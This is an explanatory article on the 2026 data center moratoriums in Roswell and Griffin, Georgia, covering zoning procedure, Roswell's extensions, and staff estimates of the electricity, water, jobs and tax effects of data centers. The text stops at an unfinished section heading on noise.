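# The 2026 data center moratoriums in Roswell and Griffin, Georgia

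## Data centers, zoning codes and moratoriums

On January 12, 2026, the city council of Roswell, Georgia, voted to stop accepting applications for new data centers for 90 days. The next day the council of Griffin, another city in metro Atlanta, voted 7–0 for a 180-day pause that also covered cryptocurrency mining.

Both councils used a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. Roswell's was to end on April 12, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026), and Griffin's would run until July, WSB-TV (2026) reported. Meanwhile, staff in each city were to review the local development code and propose rules for data centers.

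### What a data center does and how large it gets

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Streaming a film, saving a photo to the cloud, checking a bank balance and asking a chatbot a question all rely on data centers. According to *Data Centers in Georgia*, a guide for residents from the climate group Drawdown Georgia, big projects can also include their own substations and power lines, water and sewage pipes, and backup generators with fuel tanks.

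The usual names for types of data center mix two criteria, who uses the building and how large it is. In Drawdown Georgia's guide, an *enterprise* data center mainly serves one company's own needs, while a *colocation* center provides space, power and cooling to many customers. An *edge* center is a small one placed near its users to cut delay. A *hyperscale* center is a very large facility or campus designed so that its owner can add computing capacity quickly.

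Roswell's planners, in their staff report on data centers, classified these types by electrical power, measured in megawatts (MW). Edge centers use up to 1 MW, enterprise centers 1 to 7.5 MW and colocation centers 7.5 to 90 MW, with hyperscale centers at the top. A 5 MW building shared by a dozen firms is therefore a colocation center by use but an enterprise center on Roswell's scale. Power is probably the better measure for a city writing rules, since the cooling equipment and generators that bother neighbors tend to grow with it.

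Roswell's staff equate 1 MW with the demand of about 746 households, while the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Centers Community Considerations* (2026) uses 650 homes. The same presentation puts a small data center today at about 50 MW, and proposals at upwards of 1,000 MW. A 50 MW data center falls in the middle of Roswell's colocation band. At Roswell's ratio, it would match the demand of about 37,300 households, roughly every household in the city if its approximately 93,000 residents average 2.5 per household.

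Computers for AI sit closer together than conventional ones and may need much more power and cooling per square foot, so a building of ordinary size can place an unusual load on the grid. AI has also made data center sites larger. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans a $20 billion campus of 4.4 million square feet in Effingham County, near Savannah. The campus would have 22 times the minimum floor area in a draft moratorium that Savannah's council considered in August 2026, which applied to data centers of at least 10 MW and 200,000 square feet.

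### Why metro Atlanta attracts them, and how many there are

Data centers need electricity, water, labor and cheap land, and for some years developers have found enough of each around Atlanta. Georgia also gives data centers sales-tax breaks, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covers in its series *Data Centers in Georgia*. The series' overview cites the real estate firm CBRE, which ranked Atlanta the sixth-largest data center market in 2022 and the second-largest in the world by 2025.

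CBRE counted 2,076 MW of data centers under construction in metro Atlanta in the first half of 2025 and nearly 2,900 MW a year later. The region had by then passed Northern Virginia for the first time to lead the country, according to *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (Hansen, 2026). Tenants have already committed to about 80% of the space being built. At the end of June, 1.6% of existing data center space was vacant, compared with around 9% of the region's warehouse space and 25% of its office space. A CBRE executive told Hansen that power was the only limit on construction. Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, attributes most of the growth in its demand forecast to data centers. CBRE's figures understate total construction because the firm typically leaves out sites that companies build for their own use.

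Estimates of the number of data centers in Georgia vary widely. The most recent figure, from August 2026, is about 160 active and planned facilities. *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* (Van Brimmer, 2026) attributes it to the marketing firm Datacenters.com. Around the time of Roswell's vote, WSB Radio's *Roswell becomes latest metro Atlanta city to pause new data centers* cited a University of Georgia report that listed more than 60 operating, 35 under construction and nearly 250 announced, or about 345 in all.

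Most of that gap probably comes from announced projects. The university's count includes only about 95 operating and unfinished sites, well below the Datacenters.com total. Developers can announce projects and never build them, so the figure of about 95 is more reliable for early 2026. Neither count is weighted by size, so a 1 MW edge center adds as much to the total as a gigawatt campus.

### Roswell and Griffin

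The University of Georgia report placed most of the announced projects in metro Atlanta, with Fulton County among the leading locations. Roswell, in the northern part of the county about 20 miles from downtown Atlanta, had about 93,000 residents in the 2020 census. Little open land remains in the city, and the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District observes that most developers proposing data centers in the region are looking for larger tracts. A smaller operator moving into an empty commercial building therefore seems more plausible in Roswell than a gigawatt campus. Savannah's economic development authority has seen operators explore such conversions within Savannah's city limits.

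Griffin, the seat of Spalding County, is smaller than Roswell, with about 23,000 people in the 2020 census. It is roughly 40 miles south of Atlanta and closer to the open land that developers want. By May 2025, developers were scouting sites as far out as Griffin and neighboring Butts County, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Meeting Focuses on Georgia's Data Center Growth* (2025).

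### How a zoning code decides what goes where

Georgia cities control private building mainly through zoning. Roswell and Griffin each keep their zoning rules in a Unified Development Code (UDC), a single document that sets the districts, the uses allowed in each, and the standards for buildings and sites. Roswell's *General Provisions*, for example, divide the whole city into districts and fix their boundaries on an official map. Each group of districts (residential, downtown historic, employment and so on) has a table of uses.

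The table in the City of Roswell's *Civic and Open Space Districts* uses letters to show how much say elected officials have over a land use. P marks a permitted use, and L marks a limited use, which must also meet a written standard specific to that use. Both are allowed "by right", so an owner who meets the written rules doesn't need a council vote. C marks a conditional use, which the council must approve project by project. Many other governments call this a special use.

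Effingham County allows data centers by right on land zoned for heavy industry. OpenAI had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, and residents learned of the $20 billion campus only when the company announced it. Van Brimmer reported that Savannah's mayor later suggested making data centers a special use in his city, so that both the planning commission and the council would review each proposal.

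Many uses appear in no table at all, and data centers were in that position in both cities in January 2026. Under the City of Roswell's *Use Provisions*, the code prohibits an unlisted use unless the Zoning Director, the official who administers the code, finds it similar to a listed one. The director must weigh twelve criteria. Some of them, such as the number of employees and of vehicle trips, would make a data center look like a quiet warehouse. Others, such as the amount of floor area given over to equipment and the likely impact on surrounding properties, might not. If the director finds no match, the use needs a text amendment, a change to the wording of the code itself. (A rezoning, by contrast, leaves the wording alone and moves one property from one district to another.)

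### One application, from first meeting to moratorium

The City of Roswell's *Administration*, the code's article on reviews and permits, requires a company that wants to build a 50 MW data center on its own land to start by meeting with the Zoning Director. If the director finds that a data center resembles no listed use, the company has no application it can file to add one. Owners may apply for a rezoning or a conditional use permit, but not for an amendment to the code's text. The Historic Preservation Commission has a narrow power to start amendments for the historic district. Otherwise, only the council, the Planning Commission that advises it, or the director can start one, so the company can only lobby for new wording and wait.

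Now suppose the council has already changed the text and made data centers a conditional use in one employment district, and the company's parcel lies in a different district. The company needs both a rezoning and a conditional use permit. Its application goes through these steps:

1. City staff check that the application is complete and send it to city departments and outside agencies. If the project is large enough to count as a Development of Regional Impact, Georgia also requires state and regional review before the city can approve it.
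2. The company shows its concept to the Design Review Board and presents the project at a neighborhood meeting. The code treats this meeting as the start of a discussion, and nobody has to take minutes.
3. The Zoning Director certifies that the plans meet the written requirements of the code. After that the company cannot change them before the first hearing.
4. The Planning Commission holds a public hearing, after at least 15 days' notice, and has 65 days to make a recommendation.
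5. The council holds a second hearing. It then has 65 days to approve the project, approve it with conditions, deny it or send it back to the commission.

For both kinds of approval, the code's criteria include whether the city and other providers can supply enough roads, schools, water, wastewater treatment and other services. The code does not list electricity, but it describes its criteria as guidance and not as complete. If the council refuses, the company has 30 days to appeal to Fulton County Superior Court, and the city will not accept another such application for the same land for a year.

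After the council approves a project, the company still needs other approvals. The Design Review Board must approve the design plan for any new commercial building of more than 5,000 square feet, but it does not have to hold a public hearing. The company also needs a land disturbance permit before it clears and grades the site, then a building permit, and then a certificate of occupancy before it can use the building. A by-right project needs these same approvals but does not have to go before the council first.

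During a moratorium, the city does not accept the company's application, so none of the deadlines above starts to run. What else stops depends on the moratorium's wording. DeKalb County's *Data Center Moratorium Extension* (2025) covers rezonings and special land use permits, but also the permits a developer needs to grade the land and build, the business license, and the certificate of occupancy. It also applies to expansions of existing data centers. A moratorium this broad can stop a project well after its zoning is settled, unless the developer has a vested right, meaning a legal right to proceed under the rules in force when it applied or won approval.

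Vested rights are also a large part of why cities adopt moratoriums. Announcing stricter rules without one gives developers a reason to file under the old rules before the new ones take effect. The stated purpose of the *Savannah Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* is to "preserve the status quo" while the city develops regulations. Georgia law limits the length and scope of such moratoriums, and Griffin conceded in its resolution that it could regulate data centers but not ban them altogether.

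To change the zoning code, the city has to put its own text amendment through the two hearings during the moratorium. In Roswell, the Planning Commission and the council may take up to 65 days each, or 130 days in total, not counting the weeks staff spend on research and drafting. They can move faster, but a 90-day moratorium leaves them little spare time. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, an advocacy guide, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the proposals and respond. Griffin's council chose 180 days. If a moratorium runs out before the new text is ready, the council must either extend it or take applications under the old code.

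## Roswell's 90-day moratorium and its extensions

The Roswell City Council unanimously passed the moratorium, Resolution 2026-01-01, on January 12, 2026, at the same meeting where Mayor Mary Robichaux and three council members took office. Councilmember Sarah Beeson moved the resolution, and Allen Sells seconded it.

WSB-TV (2026) called the measure an ordinance, but it was a resolution, and it left the wording of the Unified Development Code alone.

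### What the January vote stopped, and why

The moratorium blocked both applications and approvals, WSB-TV reported. If so, a company that had already filed would also have had to wait, unless it had a vested right to proceed. There is no sign that any company had filed. FOX 5 Atlanta, WSB-TV and WSB Radio covered the vote but named no data center proposed in Roswell. The council in Covington, east of Atlanta, ratified its own pause eight days later, and the online dataset *Georgia Moratoria* lists new annexation and development requests among the reasons.

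Roswell called its measure a "temporary emergency moratorium." The news coverage mentions no sudden event that would explain the word "emergency." The urgency probably came from the risk that a company would apply before the city had decided what to allow.

Council members wanted to know whether the city should allow hyperscale data centers, according to Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on local reporting. But the moratorium applied to new data centers generally, and none of the coverage mentions a minimum size, so even an edge center using less than 1 MW would apparently have had to wait. Savannah's draft, by contrast, set thresholds for power and floor area.

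Hoodline, citing the public radio station WABE, reports that Beeson told colleagues the code had to be able to handle data centers without overwhelming local utilities. Robichaux presented the pause as a way to find out what resources data centers would need. City officials told WSB Radio that staff would look at utility use, the power grid and environmental effects, and that the pause would not necessarily lead to new restrictions or a permanent ban. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that the council wanted time, but not that its members agreed on what to do with data centers afterwards.

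Some residents already opposed data centers. Derek Wood told WSB Radio that one might bring the city attractive revenue in the short term, but that people in Roswell would regret it 30 years later. He objected to giving so much land to a building that employs few people, mostly security guards and the occasional technician. That objection is stronger in Roswell than it would be in a rural county because the city has little open land left. At later hearings, residents raised concerns about the nearby Chattahoochee River and the extra load on the electrical grid.

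### How the city counted the days

The council extended the moratorium on March 23, almost three weeks before it was due to end, and again on June 22. Each new period began on the date of the vote and overlapped with the rest of the old one.

| Council vote | Length of new period | End date | Days added to the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 90 days | April 12 | 90 |
| March 23 | 95 days | June 26 | 75 |
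| June 22 | 90 days | September 20 | 86 |

The city appears to have counted the 95-day March extension from the date of the vote rather than from April 12, when the first period ended. Hoodline gives the end date as June 26, exactly 95 days after the vote, whereas counting from April 12 would have given July 16. The June extension follows the same method. *Mayor and Council*, an online summary of the June 22 agenda, gives an end date of September 20, exactly 90 days after that meeting. The three periods add up to 275 days, but because they overlapped, the moratorium covered only 251.

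The extension was probably set at 95 days because of the council's calendar. Another 90 days from March 23 would have run out on Sunday, June 21, the day before a council meeting. The extra five days kept the moratorium in force through that meeting, so the council could renew it without a gap.

Secondary sources have misreported these dates. A national dataset of moratoriums lists Roswell's as having expired in April, when the original 90 days were due to end, but the March extension was already in force by then. Hoodline's June 7 article says staff planned to seek a third extension that would last through June 26. Staff were actually about to request the second extension, and June 26 was when the existing one ended.

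### Why the council needed more time in June

In early June, a proposed text amendment that would make "data center" a use in the city's development code was still with the Planning Commission. At a special meeting on June 4, the commission voted unanimously to postpone the amendment until June 16, according to *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting*, a summary of the minutes. Hoodline reports that the commissioners had first heard a staff presentation based on a 27-page research report.

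The delay meant that even if the commission made its recommendation on June 16, the council would have ten days and one regular meeting, on June 22, before the moratorium ended. Staff had already said they would ask for an extension. The council granted one on June 22 to allow more work on the ordinance, according to a meeting summary on the government-contracting site Govly.

The original 90 days were too short for the work the council had asked staff to do. By June 22 the moratorium had been in force for 161 days, and the second extension took its planned length well past the 180 days Griffin had chosen at the outset. Extending in stages required the council to vote in public each time it wanted to continue the moratorium, but it also made it harder for companies interested in Roswell to know when they could apply.

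### After September 20

The moratorium's latest confirmed end date is September 20. No record was found of a third extension or an early repeal, so its status in December 2026 is uncertain.

The moratorium's expiration date fell on a Sunday, between council meetings if the council kept to its usual second and fourth Mondays. To avoid a gap, the council would have had to extend the moratorium by its September 14 meeting. Another 90 days from that vote would have lasted until December 13, so a single further extension could still be in force in early December.

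If the moratorium lapsed before the city adopted new rules, any proposal would again fall under the old code, which did not list data centers as a use.

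## What Roswell's study found on electricity, water, taxes and jobs

Roswell's staff completed their 27-page report on data centers in April 2026, during the first extension of the moratorium. They interviewed Georgia Power, Amazon, OpenAI and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. The report covers electricity, water, taxes, jobs, noise, fire safety and possible zoning rules.

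Staff apparently had no project to examine, since no company had publicly proposed a data center in Roswell. The electricity forecasts came from Georgia Power. For water and jobs, staff multiplied a general rate, such as gallons per kilowatt-hour, by the size of a hypothetical building. These estimates depend heavily on the rate, and staff used the wrong one for water.

All four interviewees gain when companies build more data centers. Amazon and OpenAI need the computing capacity, the coalition represents the companies that provide it, and Georgia Power sells the electricity. They are good sources on how data centers operate, but their answers about who pays for the grid that supplies them need checking against the state regulator's record and independent research.

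### Georgia Power's forecasts

In 2022 Georgia Power expected demand to grow by 400 MW over seven years. In 2025 it forecast growth of 8,500 MW over a seven-year period, more than 21 times as much. At the staff's ratio of 746 households per megawatt, that growth equals the demand of about 6.3 million households, far more than Georgia has.

National research supports the direction of the change. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, models data center electricity use from shipments of servers and other equipment. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (176 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. In its previous report, from 2016, the laboratory projected that use would stay flat through 2020, because its scenarios did not include the rise of AI. Georgia Power's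 2022 forecast may also have left out the rise of AI.

The laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), extends the forecast to 2030. It estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity. Its estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the 2024 report's range, so the outlook for that year has changed little with newer data.

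It is harder to judge whether 8,500 MW is the right size for Georgia. That much demand, running nonstop, would use about 74 TWh a year, roughly 16% of the growth that Smith and colleagues expect from data centers nationwide between 2024 and 2030. The periods differ slightly, and some of Georgia Power's growth will come from other customers, but that is still a large share for one utility. Metro Atlanta is at least a plausible place for it. CBRE counted nearly 2,900 MW under construction there in mid-2026, which would account for about a third of the forecast if Georgia Power served all of it. Much of the rest would have to come from projects that developers have not started.

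Smith and colleagues also give a range for 2030 of 521 to 843 TWh, from about 20% below their central estimate to 30% above it. If Georgia Power's forecast were off by the same proportions, growth would be between 6,800 and 11,000 MW. The uncertainty for Georgia is probably wider, because a developer that chooses Texas over Georgia changes Georgia's total but not the country's.

Georgia Power is already building for the growth. Herrera, writing for the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), the elected body that regulates the utility, has approved Georgia Power's plan to add nearly 9,885 MW of new generation. Someone will still have to pay for the power plants if the data centers never arrive or later leave.

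### Who pays for the new power plants

Georgia Power told Roswell's staff that serving data centers would not affect its other customers. To support this, the staff report cites a state rule on billing customers above 100 MW, which it dates to January 2026. The Georgia Public Service Commission unanimously approved the rule a year earlier, on January 23, 2025, according to its *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). It approved the detailed billing framework on April 15, 2025. The rule was therefore almost a year old when Roswell's council first voted on its moratorium, and was not a response to the concerns of early 2026.

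The rule lets Georgia Power sign contracts of up to 15 years with very large customers, up from five, and charge them for power plants and transmission lines as well as equipment at their own sites. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations*, the customer pays its ordinary charges or a minimum bill, whichever is higher, in each billing period. A customer that ends its contract early owes the minimum bill for every remaining period.

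Suppose a data center signs a 15-year contract with a hypothetical minimum bill of $4 million a month. It pays $5 million in a month when its ordinary charges are $5 million, but still pays $4 million when they are only $2 million. If it closes after ten years, it owes the minimum for the remaining 60 months, or $240 million. Without the minimum, Georgia Power would have to recover the cost of the idle power plants from other customers or absorb it.

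How well this protects households depends on where Georgia Power sets the minimum. The PSC's staff thought the approach reasonable in concept, but as of April 2025 the company had given them a framework and no calculation they could reproduce. They could not tell whether the minimum bills would be high enough without seeing the amounts in actual contracts. The commission can raise ordinary rates later, but under the framework it cannot revise the minimum bill in the same way. As costs rise over 15 years, a fixed minimum could cover less of the costs left behind if the customer leaves.

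The review process favors approval. Georgia Power must file each large contract at least 30 days before signing it. If the PSC's staff do not object within 30 days, the contract goes through. If they do object, it still goes through unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. However, under the order, Georgia Power must use its discretion so that existing customers do not bear "any of the costs" of adding large ones. The January announcement had also said that data centers would pay for the power plants and lines needed to serve them.

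For Roswell, the more serious problem is the PSC's 100 MW threshold. On the staff's scale, edge, enterprise and colocation data centers all use 90 MW or less, so the rule would cover only hyperscale data centers, the kind Roswell has least room for. A 20 MW data center in a converted office building would pay ordinary rates under an ordinary contract. A developer could not avoid the rule by dividing a big project into smaller buildings on adjoining land, because the PSC adds together the load on contiguous tracts, but the PSC would count separate sites around the city individually.

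This gap probably matters little to Roswell's electric bills, because 20 MW is less than a quarter of one percent of the growth Georgia Power expects. For the same reason, a moratorium can do little to hold those bills down. Georgia Power spreads its costs over customers across the state, so if large data centers elsewhere raise rates, Roswell households will pay more whether or not the city allows any. The council has better reason to ask how a project would affect the local substation and lines, which a statewide forecast doesn't cover.

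The industry and the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) both argue that data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. A utility has large fixed costs, and a new customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover them. In April 2024 the PSC ordered Georgia Power to ensure that revenue from data centers would reduce residential bills, according to a PSC fact sheet. The company also had to report on new data centers every quarter and study how to divide costs among customers.

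*The Data Center Question* (Buis, 2026) quotes Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator from Rome, Georgia, as saying that "a lot of hidden costs" end up with consumers. Hufstetler argued that Georgia Power has an incentive to build expensive things because it profits from them, and that this makes rates rise faster. Regulated utilities do have this incentive, because they earn a return on what they invest. It applies even when a large customer pays its full share, since the utility also chooses how much to build.

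Rate increases that the PSC has approved since late 2022 have added about $43 to the average customer's bill, according to company data reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Data centers probably weren't the main cause of the earliest increases, because Georgia Power was forecasting little growth in 2022. The newspaper also pointed out that the 2025 rule did not change the rates for data centers. The company's assurance to Roswell is best read as a commitment that the PSC has told it to keep. Evidence that it has done so would be in the large contracts and the next few rate cases.

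### The water estimate

Staff used a rate of 1.2 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 1 MW data center at full load uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, so it would use 1,200 gallons of water an hour. A 20 MW data center would use 24,000 gallons an hour, or 576,000 a day. That is about as much as 1,900 households would use at 300 gallons a day each.

The staff's rate almost exactly matches a published estimate, but most or all of that water never passes through the data center. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that generating the electricity US data centers used in 2023 consumed 4.52 liters (1.19 gallons) of water per kilowatt-hour. Steam power plants lose water to evaporation during cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it from their surface.

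Data centers use an average of 0.36 liters of water on site per kilowatt-hour, or just under a tenth of a gallon, according to the laboratory. It put the national totals for 2023 at about 66 billion liters on site and nearly 800 billion at power plants. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported the same finding as 17 billion gallons used directly and 12 times as much used indirectly.

At the on-site rate, a data center uses about 95 gallons of water an hour for each megawatt. The 20 MW data center would use about 1,900 gallons an hour, or 46,000 gallons a day, about as much as 150 households.

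| Rate | 1 MW, gallons per hour | 20 MW, gallons per hour | 20 MW, gallons per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roswell staff: 1.2 gallons per kWh | 1,200 | 24,000 | 576,000 |
| On-site average, 2023: 0.36 liters per kWh | 95 | 1,900 | 46,000 |
| On-site average projected after 2023: 0.45 to 0.48 liters per kWh | 119 to 127 | 2,400 to 2,500 | 57,000 to 61,000 |
| Lowest reported on-site rate: 0.1 liters per kWh | 26 | 530 | 13,000 |
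| Highest reported on-site rate: 9.0 liters per kWh | 2,400 | 47,600 | 1,140,000 |

The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 90. Both come from EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electric power industry, which collected them from various sources. A data center with very water-intensive cooling could use as much water on site as Roswell's staff estimated, or even twice as much, but their estimate is about 12 times too high for an average design.

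The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, reports a similarly wide range, with individual data centers withdrawing from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons of water a day. Those figures cover both small buildings and huge campuses, so they are less useful than EPRI's rates for comparing designs.

The laboratory's average comes from a model that assumes operators run their cooling systems as designed, but some large facilities report using more water than the model predicts for similar equipment. The laboratory also expected average on-site water use to rise after 2023, partly because of liquid-cooled AI servers. Its 2026 update covers electricity and does not revise the water figures.

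An annual average can also understate water use in summer. Some data centers use outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. If the 20 MW data center evaporated all its water for the year in a quarter of the year, it would need about 183,000 gallons on each of those days. Residents are also likely to be watering lawns on hot days, when rivers are likely to be low. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District describes metro Atlanta as prone to drought, with one of the smallest surface water supplies of any major metropolitan area.

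The correction matters to Roswell because a local water system that could not spare 576,000 gallons a day might be able to supply 46,000. On-site use also depends heavily on the cooling system, so the city can ask an applicant which system it plans to use, how much water it will need on its peak day and whether it will accept a limit. Asking these questions does little about water that evaporates at a power plant in another county.

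Closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, is the usual way to address concerns about local water, but it can use more electricity. On average nationally, a data center accounts for 0.36 liters of water consumed on site and 4.52 liters at power plants for every kilowatt-hour it uses. If closed-loop cooling cut the on-site figure to zero but raised electricity use by more than 8%, total water consumption would rise. Roswell might still prefer it because it would save water from the city's own supply. But it would shift some water use elsewhere and add to the electricity demand that council members also worry about.

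Data centers still add to water use at power plants. Facilities Dive summarized an August 2026 report from Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, on seven states that host around half of US data centers, including Georgia. In those states, 66% of electricity generation uses water from areas under medium-high or extremely high water stress. Ceres also projected that data centers' indirect water use could rise by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030. That increase is much larger than the total of about 0.8 trillion gallons that the Lawrence Berkeley figures would imply for 2030 at the 2023 rate. Ceres is probably counting all the water that power plants withdraw, including what they return to the river.

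If Roswell counts the water used to generate electricity, it should count it for every kind of building. The average for all US electricity is 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour, only slightly below the figure for data centers. Offices and houses also use water indirectly, in proportion to the electricity they use. Data centers stand out because they use so much electricity, which staff had already covered under another heading.

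The industry's side of the argument has some support close to Roswell. The Citizen's *Proposed Highway 85 Data Center Heads to Fayetteville Planning Commission* reported that an official of the Fayette County Development Authority, south of Atlanta, said a large campus by the developer QTS would use about as much water as 50 homes once complete. At 300 gallons a day per home, that is 15,000 gallons a day. An average data center would use that much at less than 7 MW. The figure is a projection from a body that promotes development, so it is weaker evidence than a year of meter readings. If it proves accurate, it would show how much a cooling system can limit a large campus's water use.

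### Jobs for the same floor area

Staff compared how many people would work in 134,000 square feet of floor space under three uses. A data center would employ about 35 people, a warehouse 134 and offices 536. That is one worker for roughly every 3,800 square feet of data center, 1,000 of warehouse and 250 of office.

Staff also considered buildings of 80,000 and 250,000 square feet. At the same ratios, their jobs would look like this:

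| Floor area | Data center | Warehouse | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 square feet | 21 | 80 | 320 |
| 134,000 square feet | 35 | 134 | 536 |
| 250,000 square feet | 65 | 250 | 1,000 |

Statewide figures suggest that Roswell's ratio of data center jobs to floor space is about right. Georgia's data centers supported 5,471 operations jobs in 2025, according to a study by the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, which WABE covered in *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. The university separately counted about 60 operating data centers, which works out to about 90 jobs each. At Roswell's ratio, the average building would be around 350,000 square feet, which is believable for a state with several very large campuses. This is only a rough check, since the two counts may not cover the same sites.

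Building data centers employs far more people than running them, but for a shorter time. The Carl Vinson study attributed 28,350 construction-related jobs to data centers in 2025, five times the number in operations. It estimated that construction added $3.4 billion to the state's economy and operations added $823 million. Much of the construction benefit would go outside Roswell, since building crews can come from anywhere in the region. A company converting an existing building would also need fewer construction workers than one building a campus.

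The comparison favors offices less than it appears to. Staff's estimate of 536 workers assumes a full building, but about a quarter of metro Atlanta's office space was vacant in mid-2026. At that vacancy rate, the same building would hold about 400 people. If a data center operator wants an office building that has stood empty for years, the realistic short-term alternative may be no jobs at all. The 536 figure fits best where the city is deciding how to use scarce vacant land for several decades, as Derek Wood argued in January.

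### Property tax and the sales tax exemption

Staff found that a data center would pay more property tax than a warehouse or offices of the same size, because the tax applies to the servers as well as to the land and building. A warehouse may hold shelves and forklifts, but a data center's equipment can be worth more than the building.

Georgia generally taxes property on 40% of its market value, so servers worth $100 million would add $40 million to Roswell's tax base. At an assumed city rate of 5 mills, or $5 per $1,000 of taxable value, they would bring the city $200,000 in the first year. Fulton County and the school system would collect their own taxes on the same equipment.

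Servers lose value quickly. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about five years. If the servers lost value evenly over that time, the city's $200,000 would shrink to $160,000 in the second year and $40,000 in the fifth. Buying new servers would restore it. A city with one data center would therefore depend on one company's replacement schedule for part of its revenue, which is a good reason to spend the money on one-off projects before permanent staff. The city would also receive less than $200,000 if a local development authority had granted the company a property tax abatement.

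Since 2018, Georgia has exempted qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on servers and some construction materials, according to the State of Georgia's full version of the Carl Vinson study. To qualify, a company must invest a minimum amount and create a minimum number of jobs. The smaller data centers that seem most likely in Roswell might not qualify, in which case their operators would pay sales tax on servers that hyperscale operators could buy tax-free.

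The same study estimated that 70% of data center construction would have happened without the tax exemption. The state gave up roughly half a billion dollars, WABE reported, and could have collected most of it while keeping most of the development. The study still found a net gain for Georgia's economy. If most companies would have come to Georgia without the tax break, Roswell can probably set some conditions without losing them. But this is an inference from a statewide figure, and companies have many more alternatives to Roswell, including neighboring suburbs, than to Georgia.

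The best evidence for the industry's tax argument comes from Northern Virginia, where officials in some counties have cut residents' property tax rates thanks to data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Those counties have been adding data centers for far longer than Georgia has, and in far greater numbers than Roswell could hold. One 20 MW building would not allow similar cuts. The Carl Vinson study found that four new data centers in metro Atlanta raised the value of the land they occupied, which increased local property tax collections.

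A data center also costs a city little to serve. The City of Round Rock, a suburb of Austin, Texas, tells its residents that data centers create little traffic, rarely need emergency services and help offset homeowners' taxes. The 35 people working in a data center would add little traffic compared with the 536 in an office building. They would also buy fewer lunches nearby, which a council that wants a lively commercial district may count as a loss even if the tax revenue is higher.

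Fayette County's experience suggests that the tax benefit can be real but have limits. Its development authority says a stronger tax base helps keep rates down for homeowners, but it is no longer looking to recruit data centers, The Citizen reported. The authority says it wants a diversified economy partly to avoid relying too much on any single industry.

Data centers can also strain public services before the revenue arrives. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarizes the Carl Vinson study, warned that they could strain the electric grid and local water and sewer systems in the short term, but could also bring investment to replace aging infrastructure. In Roswell, which happens first would depend on what the city requires a developer to pay for before a data center opens.

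## The rules Roswell drafted for data centers

In their April report on the industry, Roswell's staff advised the city to define data centers as a separate use, divide them into classes by size, and require council approval for the larger ones. They also recommended wider buffers, closed-loop cooling, a noise limit of about 50 decibels, and detailed disclosure from every applicant, regardless of project size. By June a text amendment on data centers was before the Planning Commission, but there is no confirmation that the council adopted it.

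### A definition and size classes

With a separate definition, the Zoning Director can no longer classify a data center as a warehouse or another listed use. The definition has to exclude ordinary server rooms, since hospitals and banks also have computers, batteries and cooling equipment. Such definitions usually cover only buildings whose main purpose is computing.

Staff took their size classes from a draft ordinance in DeKalb County, east of Atlanta. The classes let the council leave the smallest projects to staff and hold hearings on the rest, instead of using the same approval process for a 500-kilowatt edge center and a 90 MW facility. Requiring council approval also lets the city negotiate conditions for a particular site, such as a cap on water use on the hottest days or limits on the hours when the operator tests its generators.

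A limit on power is harder to enforce than a limit on floor area, because an operator can go from 6 MW to 8 MW by installing servers that draw more power, without enlarging the building. To prevent that, the city could define a facility's size as the most power its utility connection can deliver, and require a new approval before the operator increases that capacity. It would also need to combine the capacity of neighboring buildings under the same operator, as the Georgia Public Service Commission does for its 100 MW billing rule.

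### Disclosure for projects below the state's threshold

Georgia already requires disclosure from projects large enough to count as Developments of Regional Impact (DRIs). The threshold varies by type of development. For industrial buildings in metropolitan areas, the state's general threshold has long been 500,000 square feet, but the Atlanta Regional Commission, which runs the reviews around Atlanta, can use its own.

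The developer of a DRI fills in standard forms with the project's value when complete, the local taxes it will generate, its daily water demand and sewage flow, its traffic, and its solid and hazardous waste. The developer must also state how much of the site it will cover with buildings and pavement, and whether the project is likely to affect wetlands, floodplains or protected river corridors. The regional commission consults nearby governments and state agencies, then issues findings that the city must wait for but doesn't have to follow.

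A floor-area threshold suits warehouses better than data centers. A 20 MW data center in a 134,000-square-foot building, the middle size in the staff's job comparison, would draw about 150 watts per square foot. At that density, a building just under 500,000 square feet could draw almost 75 MW, more than all the households in Roswell, without reaching the general industrial threshold. The largest building in the job comparison, at 250,000 square feet, would be half the size needed to trigger a review.

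Staff therefore recommended DRI-style disclosure for data centers of any size. An applicant's engineers could supply a water figure for the actual cooling system, instead of the general rate staff had to use in their report.

Roswell would probably need to add to the state's questions, asking for example about peak electricity demand, the number of generators and the predicted sound level at the nearest home. The answers would be forecasts, and they would not be binding until the council wrote them into the conditions of approval. A disclosure rule also takes effect only when a company files, so it would not have revealed OpenAI's confidential talks with officials in Effingham County.

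### A hum that the noise code allows

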